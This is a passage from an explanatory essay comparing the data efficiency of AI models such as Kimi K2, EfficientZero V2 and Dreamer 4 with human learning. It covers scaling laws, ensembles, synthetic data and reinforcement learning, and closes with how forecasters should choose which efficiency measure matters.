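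Wang and colleagues gave the program 100,000 steps in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play per game. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the human baseline scores 1, they reported a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. The individual scores in their table give a mean of about 2.7 and a median of about 1.2. The program beat the human baseline in 15 games, but its scores varied widely from game to game.

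| Game | Human score | EfficientZero V2 | On the 0-to-1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
| Demon Attack | 1,971 | 22,774 | 12.4 |
| Pong | 14.6 | 20.8 | 1.2 |
| Ms Pacman | 6,952 | 2,251 | 0.3 |
| Seaquest | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 100 | 0.001 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 0 | 0 |

The program did best in games that reward quick reactions and give points often. It did badly in games where points are rare or the player has to explore a large maze. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and random play scores nothing. A world model can't predict a reward that the program has never received, so imagined practice doesn't help until the program first scores. A person can guess that the chicken should cross the road. In nine of the 26 games, including the last four in the table, the human score is higher than that of every learning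 program Wang and colleagues compared.

We also have to decide whether to count the imagined practice. Byrnes made this objection about AlphaZero's 40 million games against itself, and it applies here as well. The program's settings allow a rough estimate. It made about one update to its network per real step, used 256 past moments in each update, and ran 16 simulations when it re-examined a moment. If each simulation adds one imagined step, that makes

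100,000 × 256 × 16 ≈ 410 million imagined steps

or about 4,000 for every real one. At the normal speed of the games, they would take more than ten months without a break.

A person can't do this in two hours of play, because they would have to imagine about 60,000 steps per second while watching the screen. One participant in Knoche's discussion with Byrnes suggested that people run fast simulations unconsciously, but Byrnes didn't find this plausible. EfficientZero V2 is impressive if only real steps count, but it doesn't explain how people learn with so much less imagined practice.

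People may need to imagine fewer steps because they plan in larger ones. Someone planning a trip from London to Edinburgh thinks of taking the train without imagining each footstep. EfficientZero V2 simulates individual actions, so a plan that takes a person a dozen thoughts could take such a program thousands of predictions.

### Learning Minecraft from recordings

Minecraft is a harder test because collecting a diamond takes a long chain of actions. The player has to gather wood, craft tools, mine stone and iron, craft better tools and then find the diamond underground. Experienced players need about 20 minutes on average, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

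*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes Dreamer, the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples or a planned series of lessons. Every trained copy found diamonds within 100 million steps, or up to about 1,400 hours of play at 20 steps per second. Dreamer learned mostly from predicting what it would see next, rather than from rewards. Rewards may be thousands of actions apart, but every frame gives the model something to predict, which helps explain why world models save data.

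Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained a later version, Dreamer 4, on 2,541 hours of recordings of paid players, without letting it play the real game. The program first learned to predict the video, then to imitate the players and predict rewards, and finally practised in its own predictions of the game.

The researchers then tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 new worlds, for an hour each. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 percent of them and an iron pickaxe in 29 percent, but it found a diamond in only 0.7 percent, or about once every 143 hours of play. The researchers had also marked which events in the recordings counted as successes, and during the test they gave the program a series of intermediate tasks leading to the diamond. A person who had studied 2,541 hours of expert play would almost certainly do much better.

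Dreamer 4 was still a large improvement on earlier programs that learned only from recordings. The previous best, OpenAI's VPT, had learned from 270,000 hours of video, about 100 times as much as Dreamer 4. It made sticks 53 percent of the time and rarely got further. Better recordings account for some of the improvement, because VPT's designers had to guess which keys the people in its videos were pressing. A simple imitation program that Hafner and colleagues trained on the smaller set of recordings, without any imagined practice, also beat VPT.

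In another experiment, more relevant to the learner driver, they showed the model all 2,541 hours of video but included the players' key presses and mouse movements for only the first 100 hours. Its predictions of what each action would do got 85 percent of the benefit of having all the actions by one measure of image quality, and all of the benefit by another. The model learned how the world works by watching, and needed relatively little data on actions to learn what the controls do.

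A teenager learns to drive in roughly this way, with years as a passenger and then about 20 hours of practice, so the result helps explain how teenagers learn so quickly. However, it measures how well the model predicts, and good predictions don't guarantee skilled play. Even with every recorded action to learn from, Dreamer 4 found diamonds in only 0.7 percent of its runs.

### The size of the brain

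Larger networks usually learn more from each example, so the brain may need little data because it is so large. It has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, about 100 times as many as Kimi K2's trillion parameters. Patel estimates that current frontier models have roughly 5 trillion parameters, which would make the brain about 20 times as large.

The difference is greater still if we compare size with experience. Kimi K2 trained on about 15 tokens per parameter. An 18-year-old has roughly 480,000 synapses for every word they have encountered. A learner with that much spare capacity can store a single event in detail, which may be why people can remember something that happened only once. But the ratio reverses if we count what the person has seen, which comes to about 45 bits of visual data per synapse.

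Size may matter especially in self-driving cars, because the network has to fit in the car's computer. Knoche notes that Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The brain has about 3,000 times that many synapses. He also points out that Waymo and Tesla already use learned simulators in training, so the lack of a world model alone can't explain why their systems need so much data.

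All of these comparisons treat a synapse as equivalent to a parameter, but there are good reasons to think a synapse does more. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell describes a synapse as a memory, a processor and a learning device in one. Its response also changes over short periods depending on recent signals.

In other respects, a parameter does more than a synapse. A convolutional network might use the same nine parameters to look for an edge at 10,000 places in an image. The brain can't reuse a synapse in another place, so it would need 90,000 synapses to do the same thing. Many synapses also do things a language model doesn't need to do, such as controlling balance. By Cannell's figures, only about 20 billion of the brain's roughly 80 billion neurons are in the neocortex, the part most closely associated with reasoning and language.

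Other animals show that a large brain is not enough to learn from little data. According to Cannell's figures, the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neocortical neurons, nearly twice as many as a person, and an elephant has about 250 billion neurons in total. The comparison isn't perfect, since neuron counts don't measure synapses and whales don't get human schooling. But if brain size were enough, these animals should be much better than they seem to be at picking up new skills.

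### The cost of one more skill

Evolution and upbringing could explain why a model learns so little from its first trillion tokens. But Patel argues that a fully trained model still needs more examples than an educated adult, which is harder to explain that way. He points to job advertisements in which companies that supply training data recruit specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files and lawyers to write realistic securities filings. By his account, each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, far more than a programmer needs to learn another language.

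Patel adds that models practise far more than people do. A student might attempt a textbook problem once or twice, while a common form of reinforcement learning has the model attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times. He also says a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, but millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough for AI systems to do complex, open-ended work with one.

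In-context learning is a counterexample, because a trained model often needs about as many examples as a person, or fewer, to begin a new task. GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than people to learn the ARC-AGI-3 games, and no expert had to demonstrate those games first. A model can also read the manual for an unfamiliar programming tool and start using it.

Patel's examples mostly concern changes to the model's parameters, which developers make when they want a skill to be reliable and permanent, so the model and the person need to reach different levels of performance. An office worker has to learn one firm's document style, while a commercial model has to handle the styles of a million customers. Developers may need the hundreds of experts to cover this variety. They may also buy more examples than they need because examples cost little compared with the revenue from a better model,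 so we can't infer the smallest amount of data that would work from the size of a training budget.

The model generates the thousands of attempts itself, while the examples come from experts. As long as a program can check the answers, the attempts belong with imagined practice on the comparison sheet.

But in-context learning doesn't refute Patel's argument. It works best on tasks that fit in a prompt and combine abilities the model already has. A new employee spends months learning which colleagues to trust and which rules people ignore, and still knows these things a year later. A model can keep notes, but someone has to show that rereading them works as well as having learned the job. Robot control is even harder to learn from a prompt, because written instructions convey very little of the skill.

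A direct test would teach people and AI models a skill new to both, such as a programming language invented for the experiment. All of them would get the same manual and exercises, and the experimenter would count how many exercises each needed before passing a test. One group of models would work with the manual and exercises in context, with their parameters fixed. A second group would be trained on the exercises, which would change their parameters, and would take the test without the manual. If the first group needed about as many exercises as people and the second needed 100 times more, the inefficiency would lie in how models store new skills permanently.

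People may also need fewer examples because they can choose them. Suppose a metal melts at some whole number of degrees between 1 and 1,000. A learner who can choose which temperatures to test will find the melting point in about ten tests by halving the range each time, while one who only receives results at random temperatures will need about 1,500 on average. Pretraining is like the second case because the model reads whatever text comes next, whereas a student can ask about a step they didn't understand. But the program that needed 4 million actions also chose each of them, so choice helps only a learner who knows what to ask.

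### Which explanation fits which gap

| Comparison | Best-supported explanation | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar platform game | Priors about objects and controls | A factor of up to about 100, which remaining priors may or may not cover |
| Atari games with frequent points | Little gap is left once the program practises in imagination | How people manage with far fewer imagined steps |
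| Atari games with rare points | Priors about what is worth trying | How to give a program such priors without writing them by hand |
| Learning to drive | Years of earlier experience, and perhaps the size of the network | Why no machine has added driving to general experience in 30 hours |
| A new professional skill | Models need greater breadth and reliability | Lasting skills that don't fit in a prompt |
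| A first language | None that covers most of the gap | Most of a factor of up to 55,000 |

The evidence is best for games, because experimenters can change one thing at a time. Even there, the explanations depend on each other. Imagined practice is useful only after a learner has found something worth practising, and priors help the learner find it. A program that lacks both priors and imagined practice can seem to have a single large defect.

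Language has the largest measured gap in the table, and the explanations account for it least well. The count of 210 million words starts at birth, so a child has no earlier language experience to act as a prior. Evolution can't have supplied the vocabulary, because languages differ from one another and change much faster than genes. Sight probably helps a child learn what words mean, but blind children learn to speak too. A bigger network would need less text, though Patel calculates that size alone could close only a small part of the gap.

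Kimi K2 learned much more than English from its text, so some of the 55,000-fold difference isn't a difference in learning ability. If the model needed only a few billion words to match a teenager's English, the difference left to explain would be a factor of 10 or 20, and better priors and a larger network might together account for that. They would fall far short of explaining the difference if the model needed a trillion words.

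## How far computation can replace data

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on about 55,000 times as many words as an 18-year-old has encountered. Developers can't easily get much more text. According to *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), the supply of web text grows about 3 percent a year, while the computation spent on pretraining grows about fourfold. Developers can use this computation to get more from the text they have, by building a larger model, training on the same text repeatedly, training several models on it, or having a model write more text.

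### The Chinchilla scaling law

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that a short formula, now called the Chinchilla scaling law, predicted the results well:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts unseen text. A loss of 3 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 5 percent, and a loss of 2 means about 14 percent. *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of training tokens, each read once.

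The first term, *E*, is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will say next. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28. With this value of *β*, doubling the text cuts the third term by about 18 percent.

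Because the terms are added, a larger model can eliminate the second term but can't reduce the third. It can make up for missing text only by removing the error caused by a smaller model's size.

### What unlimited parameters would save

We can calculate the largest possible saving for a model trained with the best split of computation between size and data. Training takes about 6*ND* FLOP, so with a fixed budget, 1 percent more parameters means about 1 percent less text. That change lowers the size term by *α* percent and raises the data term by *β* percent. At the best split the two effects cancel:

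*α* × (size term) = *β* × (data term)

The size term is therefore *β*/*α* times the data term, and together they equal the data term multiplied by (1 + *β*/*α*). If the model became infinitely large, the size term would vanish, and the data term could grow by that factor before the loss got any worse. The data term shrinks as *D*^*β* grows, so the amount of text could fall by a factor of

(1 + *β*/*α*)^(1/*β*)

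With the original constants this is 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024, using data they recovered from the original paper's charts. They got *α* = 0.348 and *β* = 0.366, which give a factor of about 7. Patel is therefore roughly right to claim in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that infinite parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of about 10.

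The last part of the saving is also extremely expensive. These figures use the original constants and keep the loss fixed.

| Cut in text | Increase in parameters | Increase in training computation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 12 times | 3 times |
| 6 times | 100 times | 17 times |
| 8 times | 12,000 times | 1,500 times |

### Models far from the best split

Patel assumes a model trained with the best split, but many models are much smaller than that for the amount of text they read. Meta trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, while the usual rule for the best split is about 20. Developers do this because a small model is cheaper to run, so AI models use so much data partly because developers choose to reduce running costs.

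Extra parameters would help such a model much more. With the original constants, its size term is 0.175 and its data term is 0.084, so the data term could grow to 0.259, or 3.08 times its present value. The training text could then shrink by a factor of 3.08^3.57, or about 55, from 15 trillion tokens to 270 billion.

| Model | Saving with original constants | Saving with 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|
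| Any model at the best split | 8.5 times | 7 times |
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 55 times | 170 times |
| Kimi K2, counting 32 billion active parameters | 20 times | 60 times |
| Kimi K2, counting all 1 trillion parameters | 3 times | 7 times |

The Kimi K2 rows are only a rough guide, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to models that use all their parameters for every token.

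None of these predicted savings is reliable. The models behind the formula had at most about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, so applying it to an infinitely large model goes far beyond what has been tested. The two sets of constants describe much the same experiments, yet their predictions for the 8-billion-parameter model differ threefold. The formula also assumes that extra parameters never hurt, which is false when text is scarce. When Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens with ordinary methods, one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

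Still, Patel thinks people are thousands to millions of times more data-efficient than models, which is far more than a factor of 170. He concluded that people must be "on a different scaling curve altogether". The formula supports his conclusion as far as model size is concerned, but it describes models that read their text once and learn from it in the standard way, and developers can change both.

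### Repeated passes, regularization and ensembles

The simplest change is to train on the same text again. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over the same text work almost as well as fresh text. After that, the benefit of each pass falls quickly. Eventually the model overfits, memorising accidental details of its training text and getting worse at predicting other text.

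Regularization methods discourage memorising. The most common one, weight decay, shrinks every parameter slightly at each update, so that only patterns the training text keeps reinforcing stay strong. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount of weight decay. With that setting, larger models kept getting better instead of overfitting.

They then trained several models on the same text, each with a different random start, and averaged their predictions. Such a group of models is called an ensemble. Averaging helps partly because each model memorises different chance patterns in the text, and the resulting errors tend to cancel out. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) derives this effect mathematically for a simplified kind of model. The models in an ensemble may also learn different features. One might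 recognise a car by its wheels and another by its headlights, so together they recognise more cars.

Kim and colleagues calculated each method's data multiplier against a baseline that was also trained repeatedly on its 200 million tokens, with the best number of passes and model size they could find.

| Method | Data multiplier | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One 1.4-billion-parameter model with strong weight decay | 2.09 | Trained |
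| One infinitely large model with strong weight decay | 2.29 | Extrapolated |
| Five 1.4-billion-parameter models, averaged | 3.75 | Trained |
| Infinitely many infinitely large models | 5.17 | Extrapolated |

The headline figure of 5.17 is therefore an estimate of an unreachable limit, but the experiments did achieve 3.75. If each of the five models made 16 passes, as the paper's settings suggest, the ensemble took roughly 50 times as much computation as the best baseline run. A single regularized model got most of the way to its own limit with only 1.4 billion parameters, so the gains from extra size came much sooner than the Chinchilla formula would imply.

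An ensemble of eight models also takes eight times as much computation to run as one of its members. Distillation reduces this computation by training a smaller "student" model to imitate the ensemble. Kim and colleagues generated new text with an ensemble of eight, then trained a student the size of one member on a mixture of that text and the original. The student kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement.

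### Slowrun and q0

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is a contest in which everyone trains on the same 100 million tokens of web text, with as much computation as they like, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. In March 2026, Q Labs reported that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, a data-efficiency multiplier of 10.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, went further in June by building an ensemble with less computation. They took many snapshots of a few long training runs instead of training every model from the beginning. The learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the parameters, rose and fell every two passes. Each rise pushed the model away from its previous solution, and each fall let it settle into a new one, which they saved.

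After the first few cycles, each new model also learned from the one before it. Ordinary training text gives one correct next word, such as "sofa" after "the cat slept on the". The earlier model's prediction might give "sofa" 30 percent, "bed" 20 percent and "carburettor" almost nothing, from which the new model can learn that "sofa" and "bed" are alike. Finally, the researchers used a small, separate set of text to decide how much weight to give each snapshot's predictions.

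With 960 passes in total, q0 reached a multiplier of 12.9. That number depends heavily on nanochat, the series of reference models that Q Labs uses to convert a loss into an equivalent amount of text. The first two multipliers in this table come from applying the same conversion to losses that Mandal and colleagues report for ordinary training.

| Method, on 100 million tokens | Total passes | Loss | Data multiplier |
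|---|---|---|---|
| One model, ordinary training | 1 | 3.802 | 2.3 |
| One model, ordinary training | 4 | 3.365 | 4.0 |
| Eight separate models, averaged | 256 | 3.048 | 10.0 |
| q0 | 256 | 3.003 | 12.0 |
| q0 | 960 | 2.987 | 12.9 |

An ordinary model that reads the text once already scores 2.3, because the reference models do very badly with so little text. Kim and colleagues used a much stronger baseline, so their 3.75 and q0's 12.9 can't be compared directly. Most of q0's multiplier comes from repeated passes and plain ensembling. The new methods raise it from 10 to 12 with the same number of passes.

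Returns also diminish quickly. In the last row, nearly four times as many passes raised the multiplier by only 0.9. The reference curve is so flat in this range that a change of 0.01 in the loss would move the multiplier by about 0.5. Mandal and colleagues also calculated a multiplier of 16 from the average score on three sets of test questions, but these scores are noisy. On one set, the 960-pass version did worse than the 256-pass version.

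### Whether the gains would hold for frontier models

Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found that the loss fell at nearly the same rate for every method as the amount of text increased. If that continues, the multiplier stays about the same at any scale. However, Kimi K2 trained on nearly 10,000 times as much text as their largest experiment, and a small difference in the rates would add up over that range.

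Time could be a more serious problem than computation. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) found that models rereading a fixed text learn best from small batches. A batch is the amount of text a model processes between updates to its parameters. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a billion tokens of text, the best batch size was a third to a fifth of what standard formulas recommend. Small batches mean more updates, and each update has to wait for the previous one, so adding chips doesn't speed up training much.

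Min estimated that a 70-billion-parameter model would need more than 20 years of training to learn nearly everything it could from 10 trillion tokens of text. A developer could stop much earlier and still get some of the benefit, or use larger batches and accept a somewhat worse result. Ensembles also save time because their models can train in parallel, but Min left them out to limit the cost of running the model.

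Replacing data with computation looks expensive but not impossible. q0 used 960 passes' worth of computation, about 75 times the 12.9 passes' worth needed to read 12.9 times as much text once. If the same trade worked for Kimi K2, training it on 1.2 trillion tokens instead of 15.5 trillion would take about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost roughly $300 million instead of $4 million. A large AI company could afford this if it had no other way to get the text, but the trade isn't worthwhile while more text is available for less.

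### Having a model write more text

Distillation already uses model-written text. Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, introduced in 2025, does this on a larger scale. It first finds pairs of related documents in the training text, such as a news report about a flood and an article on river management. It then trains a model to write the second document from the first, and uses that model to generate many new documents. Finally, it trains a new model on the original and generated text together.

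In ordinary pretraining, a model learns mostly from patterns within each document and can miss connections between documents. The generated documents make some of those connections explicit, as a student's summary of two textbooks might, but they contain no new facts about the world.

The researchers tested the method on a model with 3 billion parameters and up to a trillion training tokens, which is far closer to the frontier than a model with 200 million parameters. The method worked better than training repeatedly on the original text, and achieved a good part of the improvement that 20 times as much unique text would have brought. This doesn't mean it multiplies the data by 20, or even by 10, because the first doubling of the text brings more improvement than the last. Half of the improvement might therefore take much less than half of the extra text.

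Generated text can also do harm. In some experiments, models got worse when they trained repeatedly on their own output. Kim and colleagues avoided this by keeping the original text in the mixture.

### Asking more informative questions

Developers can also reduce the amount of data they need by choosing it better. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose the better of two answers and the model learns to give answers they prefer. In the standard method, a fixed model writes all the answers, and training starts only after people have made all their choices.

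Their system updated the model after every 64 choices. For each question, it generated 16 answers and used a hundred small networks to predict which of any two answers a person would choose. It then asked a person to choose between the two answers on which the networks disagreed most. When the question was whether a remark was positive or negative, a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" would be more informative than one between "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", which would provide almost no information.

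The system needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the standard method with 200,000, a multiplier of more than 10. However, a larger model, trained earlier on real human choices, made these choices in place of people and also judged the final results. Real people may be less consistent. Asghari and colleagues also projected a multiplier of 1,000 after a million choices, but this relies on extrapolating the standard method's results from 200,000 choices to a billion.

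This saving is unusual because it didn't clearly require more computation. The system generated eight times as many answers per question but needed only a tenth as many questions. It saved data by avoiding questions whose answers it could already predict.

### Reinforcement learning and its single bit

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is the most direct way to replace data with computation, because the model can attempt a single problem a thousand times. Patel describes this as generating synthetic data, using computation to find the good examples.

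The method works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If its chance of success is one in a thousand, a thousand attempts have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one correct answer. If its chance is one in a million, all thousand attempts will almost certainly fail, and the model learns nothing. Patel thinks this is why developers still buy so many examples from human experts, which raise the chance of success enough for practice to begin.

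Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has argued that each attempt also yields remarkably little information. When a model predicts existing text, it can compare its prediction with the correct answer at every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write thousands of tokens before it learns whether the final answer was right. If its chance of success is *p*, the result provides on average

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits

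This is at most one bit, when *p* is one half, and only 0.08 bits when the model succeeds 1 percent of the time. Ten thousand tokens of ordinary text contain about 40,000 bits by Knoche's estimate of 4 bits per token, so a 10,000-token attempt provides at most about 1/40,000 as much information. By Ord's own figure, such attempts provide less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

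Ord found signs of this in OpenAI's published charts. Raising a model's score on a mathematics test from about 20 to 80 percent seemed to take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, but only 100 times as much thinking when the model answered. Developers could make the early increases in reinforcement learning because they had started with almost none. Ord expected such increases to become impractical once reinforcement learning used as much computation as pretraining, and in October 2025 he thought that point was close.

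Models have improved a great deal since then, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show. This doesn't refute Ord's argument, because developers rarely publish how much of an improvement came from reinforcement learning and how much from longer thinking or better data. But the argument wrongly treats all bits as equally useful. Most of the information in a page of text records which of several equally good words the author happened to choose, and one bit indicating that a proof is wrong may be more useful than thousands of those bits.

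### Multipliers and their price

Reports of a data multiplier should always state the computation it requires, the baseline it is compared with, and whether it was measured on a trained system or only extrapolated.

| Result | Data multiplier | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, five models | 3.75 | About 50 times the best baseline run |
| Kim and colleagues, estimated limit | 5.17 | Unlimited |
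| Chinchilla formula, model at the best split | 7 to 8.5 | Unlimited |
| Asghari and colleagues, simulated choices | Over 10 | Similar number of generated answers |
| Mandal and colleagues, q0 | 12.9 | About 75 times one reading of the equivalent text |

We can't multiply these figures together. For example, q0 already uses a model that is very large for its 100 million tokens, so its figure includes much of the saving that extra parameters can bring.

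A multiplier of 12.9 would reduce the 55,000-fold gap between Kimi K2 and the 18-year-old to about 4,300-fold. But if Kimi K2 needed only a few billion words to match a teenager's English, the gap for English alone would be about as large as q0's multiplier.

The q0 experiment can also be compared more directly with a person, because its 100 million tokens are about 75 million words, roughly a third of what an 18-year-old has encountered. The finished ensemble correctly answered 49 percent of a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, most of which have four options. An ordinary 18-year-old would almost certainly do much better. The teenager has had science lessons and has seen ice melt, while the ensemble was trained only on a random sample of the web. But if we count repeated readings, as we do for people, the ensemble's models together processed about 340 times as many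 words as the teenager.

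## Which measure matters for which forecast

We now have figures for energy, computation, speed and data for both Kimi K2 and the 18-year-old. Which of the two looks more efficient depends on the measure, so a forecaster has to decide which measure matters before drawing conclusions.

### The completed comparison sheet

The task is the written report from the earlier calculations, which takes the person an eight-hour day and Kimi K2 a million tokens. Both get the same instructions. Nobody has given them this test, so we assume that both reach the same pass mark.

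The first table counts everything the network and the brain each used in learning, so the only priors are the network's design and the brain structure that genes build.

| Resource used to learn | Kimi K2 | 18-year-old | Who used less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 2 GWh | 3 MWh | The person, by 650 times |
| Computation | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | Unclear; the person by 5 times on central estimates |
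| Time | 6 weeks, if 2,000 chips share the work | 18 years | Kimi K2, by 150 times |
| Words | 11.6 trillion | 210 million | The person, by 55,000 times |
| Bits of text or vision | 6.2 × 10¹³ | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | Kimi K2, by 70 times |

The next table counts only the work on the report, so everything learned earlier is a prior.

| Resource used for the report | Kimi K2 | 18-year-old | Who used less |
|---|---|---|---|
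| Energy | 0.04 to 0.4 kWh | 0.16 kWh | Unclear |
| Computation | 6.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | Kimi K2, by 450 times |
| Time | 35 minutes to 6 hours | 8 hours | Kimi K2 |
| New data | The instructions | The instructions | Neither |
| Memory | 1 terabyte | 125 terabytes | Kimi K2, by 125 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 5 × 10¹³ bytes per second on 16 chips | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ bytes per second | Kimi K2, by 2 to 200 times |

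The energy lines depend heavily on the chip efficiency we assume. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Forethought, 2025) puts current chips at about 10¹³ FLOP per joule. That is 25 times our figure, probably because it describes a chip's best performance at low precision, while ours is a sustained rate and includes the energy used by supporting equipment. At Forethought's figure, training Kimi K2 would have taken only about 26 times as much energy as the person's brain used.

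A company could advertise Kimi K2 as 450 times as efficient as a teenager, and a critic could reply that it is 55,000 times less efficient, with both quoting the sheet correctly.

### A procedure for choosing the measure

Which efficiency measure matters depends on the forecast. A forecast should state what AI will do, how well and by when. The forecaster can then identify any resource whose shortage could stop that from happening, given the amounts that real designs are likely to need. Efficiency in using that resource matters to the forecast only if developers can neither buy enough of it in time nor use something else in its place.

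Suppose someone forecasts that by 2028 software will transcribe a language with 500 speakers as well as a native speaker could. The forecast might fail for lack of recordings. Electricity and chips won't be the limit, because one small model would be enough. If every speaker records 20 hours of speech, the developer has 10,000 hours. If the best available program needs 100,000 hours, money can't make up the difference, because there is nobody else to record. Recordings of related languages might replace some of the missing hours, and a program that learns from less data would have to make up the rest.

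The forecast therefore depends on whether anyone can improve the program's data efficiency by a factor of up to ten. A child's much greater efficiency is a reason to think this is possible, but the size of the gap doesn't affect the forecast.

### The case for data efficiency

People who think data efficiency matters most rely on several premises, which have different kinds of support.

One premise is that data efficiency is much of what people mean by a quick mind. Cannell said so, Chollet built a definition of intelligence on data efficiency, and Patel calls it one definition of intelligence in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. The premise seems mostly right as a claim about how people use words, but it doesn't show that forecasts depend on data efficiency. People usually judge accountants by their current skill, without asking how many attempts they needed to pass the exams.

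Another argument, and the one with the best evidence, is that developers can buy energy and computation but often can't buy data on rare or new situations. Web text grows far more slowly than the computation developers spend on pretraining. Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of forecasts that AGI is near, gives the example of psychotherapy, where privacy rules out recording most sessions, so even professors struggle to find examples for their students. High-stakes business negotiations also happen in private.

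Other kinds of expert data are for sale, though. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. Mercor, a company that supplies such experts, reportedly had revenue of about $2 billion a year by mid-2026. Nobody has measured how much of the world's work is more like banking than like psychotherapy.

The remaining premise, that work without precedent offers no training set, is almost true by definition. For example, no hospital had records of treating Covid-19 before the disease existed. But doctors knew a lot about other viruses, and a model can also combine familiar ideas in new ways. GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than people needed, although its training presumably used far more data than any person has seen.

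Supporters of the argument must therefore also assume, though they don't always say so, that a model trained inefficiently can't learn new work efficiently afterwards. That seems to be false for short games, but there is very little evidence either way for jobs that take months to learn.

### The case against it

Patel argues that a person who had to read every public program on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, to become a competent programmer would never be worth training, but that the same inefficiency may not matter in a machine. The developer trains the model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. If copies of Kimi K2 did the work of more than 55,000 people, the model would have used fewer words of training text per worker than the 18-year-old did.

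Data efficiency therefore matters most for rare jobs. Suppose a model needs 10,000 worked examples to learn a job, experts charge $100 for each, and every worker it replaces saves $45,000 a year after running costs. The examples cost $1 million, which takes about 22 worker-years to recover. That is about two hours if the model replaces 100,000 workers, but more than seven years if it replaces only three, by which time the job may have changed. A model ten times as data-efficient would recover its training cost from those three jobs in about nine months.

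Copies can also pool their experience. If one copy learns from a customer's unusual tax return, the developer can pass that lesson to every other copy, while an accountant can pass on only what colleagues have time to hear. In practice, though, the customer has to agree to this. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) notes that AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data.

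Much paid work is common enough for developers to train models to do it. Patel cites AI companies' revenue as evidence that teaching models common tasks is enormously valuable even without human-level data efficiency. Knoche argues that machines could automate jobs rapidly even if they always remained 100 times less data-efficient than people. He thinks people would keep the work that costs more to automate than it pays in wages and that changes faster than developers can retrain a model.

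One reader told Patel that worrying about data efficiency was like building a career around one's weaknesses instead of one's strengths. Patel agreed that developers should keep improving what works, but said that if models are this useful without human-like learning, a system that combined that kind of learning with a machine's speed and ability to copy itself would be far more powerful. Both points seem right, but the reader's applies to forecasts about the next few models, and Patel's to forecasts about what could follow them.

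### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Models improved a great deal in these two years, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose especially fast in 2026. Yet Patel doubts that training became much more data-efficient. Forethought is far more optimistic about rapid progress, but it also says it is unclear how much more data-efficient training has become.

This is fairly strong evidence that developers didn't need a large gain in training efficiency to make models much better over this period, because they found substitutes. Forethought argues that progress in 2025 would have been faster with more good web text, but that reinforcement learning and other new methods kept up the overall pace.

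It is weaker evidence about the next few years, since developers may run out of substitutes. Data efficiency may also have improved in ways outsiders can't see, because developers rarely publish how much data a new method needs to match an old model. To find out, someone would have to train models with the methods of 2024 and 2026 on the same text and compare them. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that models became much better at learning within a prompt, which is also a form of data efficiency.

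Patel offers more evidence that data drove the progress. Epoch AI reported that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He reasons that competitors can train on a model's answers more easily than they can copy its developer's private training methods, so a short lag suggests that data matters more than methods. But competitors could also shorten the lag by hiring a rival's staff or discovering the same methods themselves.

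### Forethought's four data bottlenecks

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI, and the improved systems then improve it faster still. In a software intelligence explosion, only the software improves, while the supply of chips stays roughly fixed. Forethought examined four ways in which a shortage of data might prevent a software intelligence explosion, or prevent the resulting systems from taking over most work. It concluded that the shortage would slow the explosion but not stop it from accelerating.

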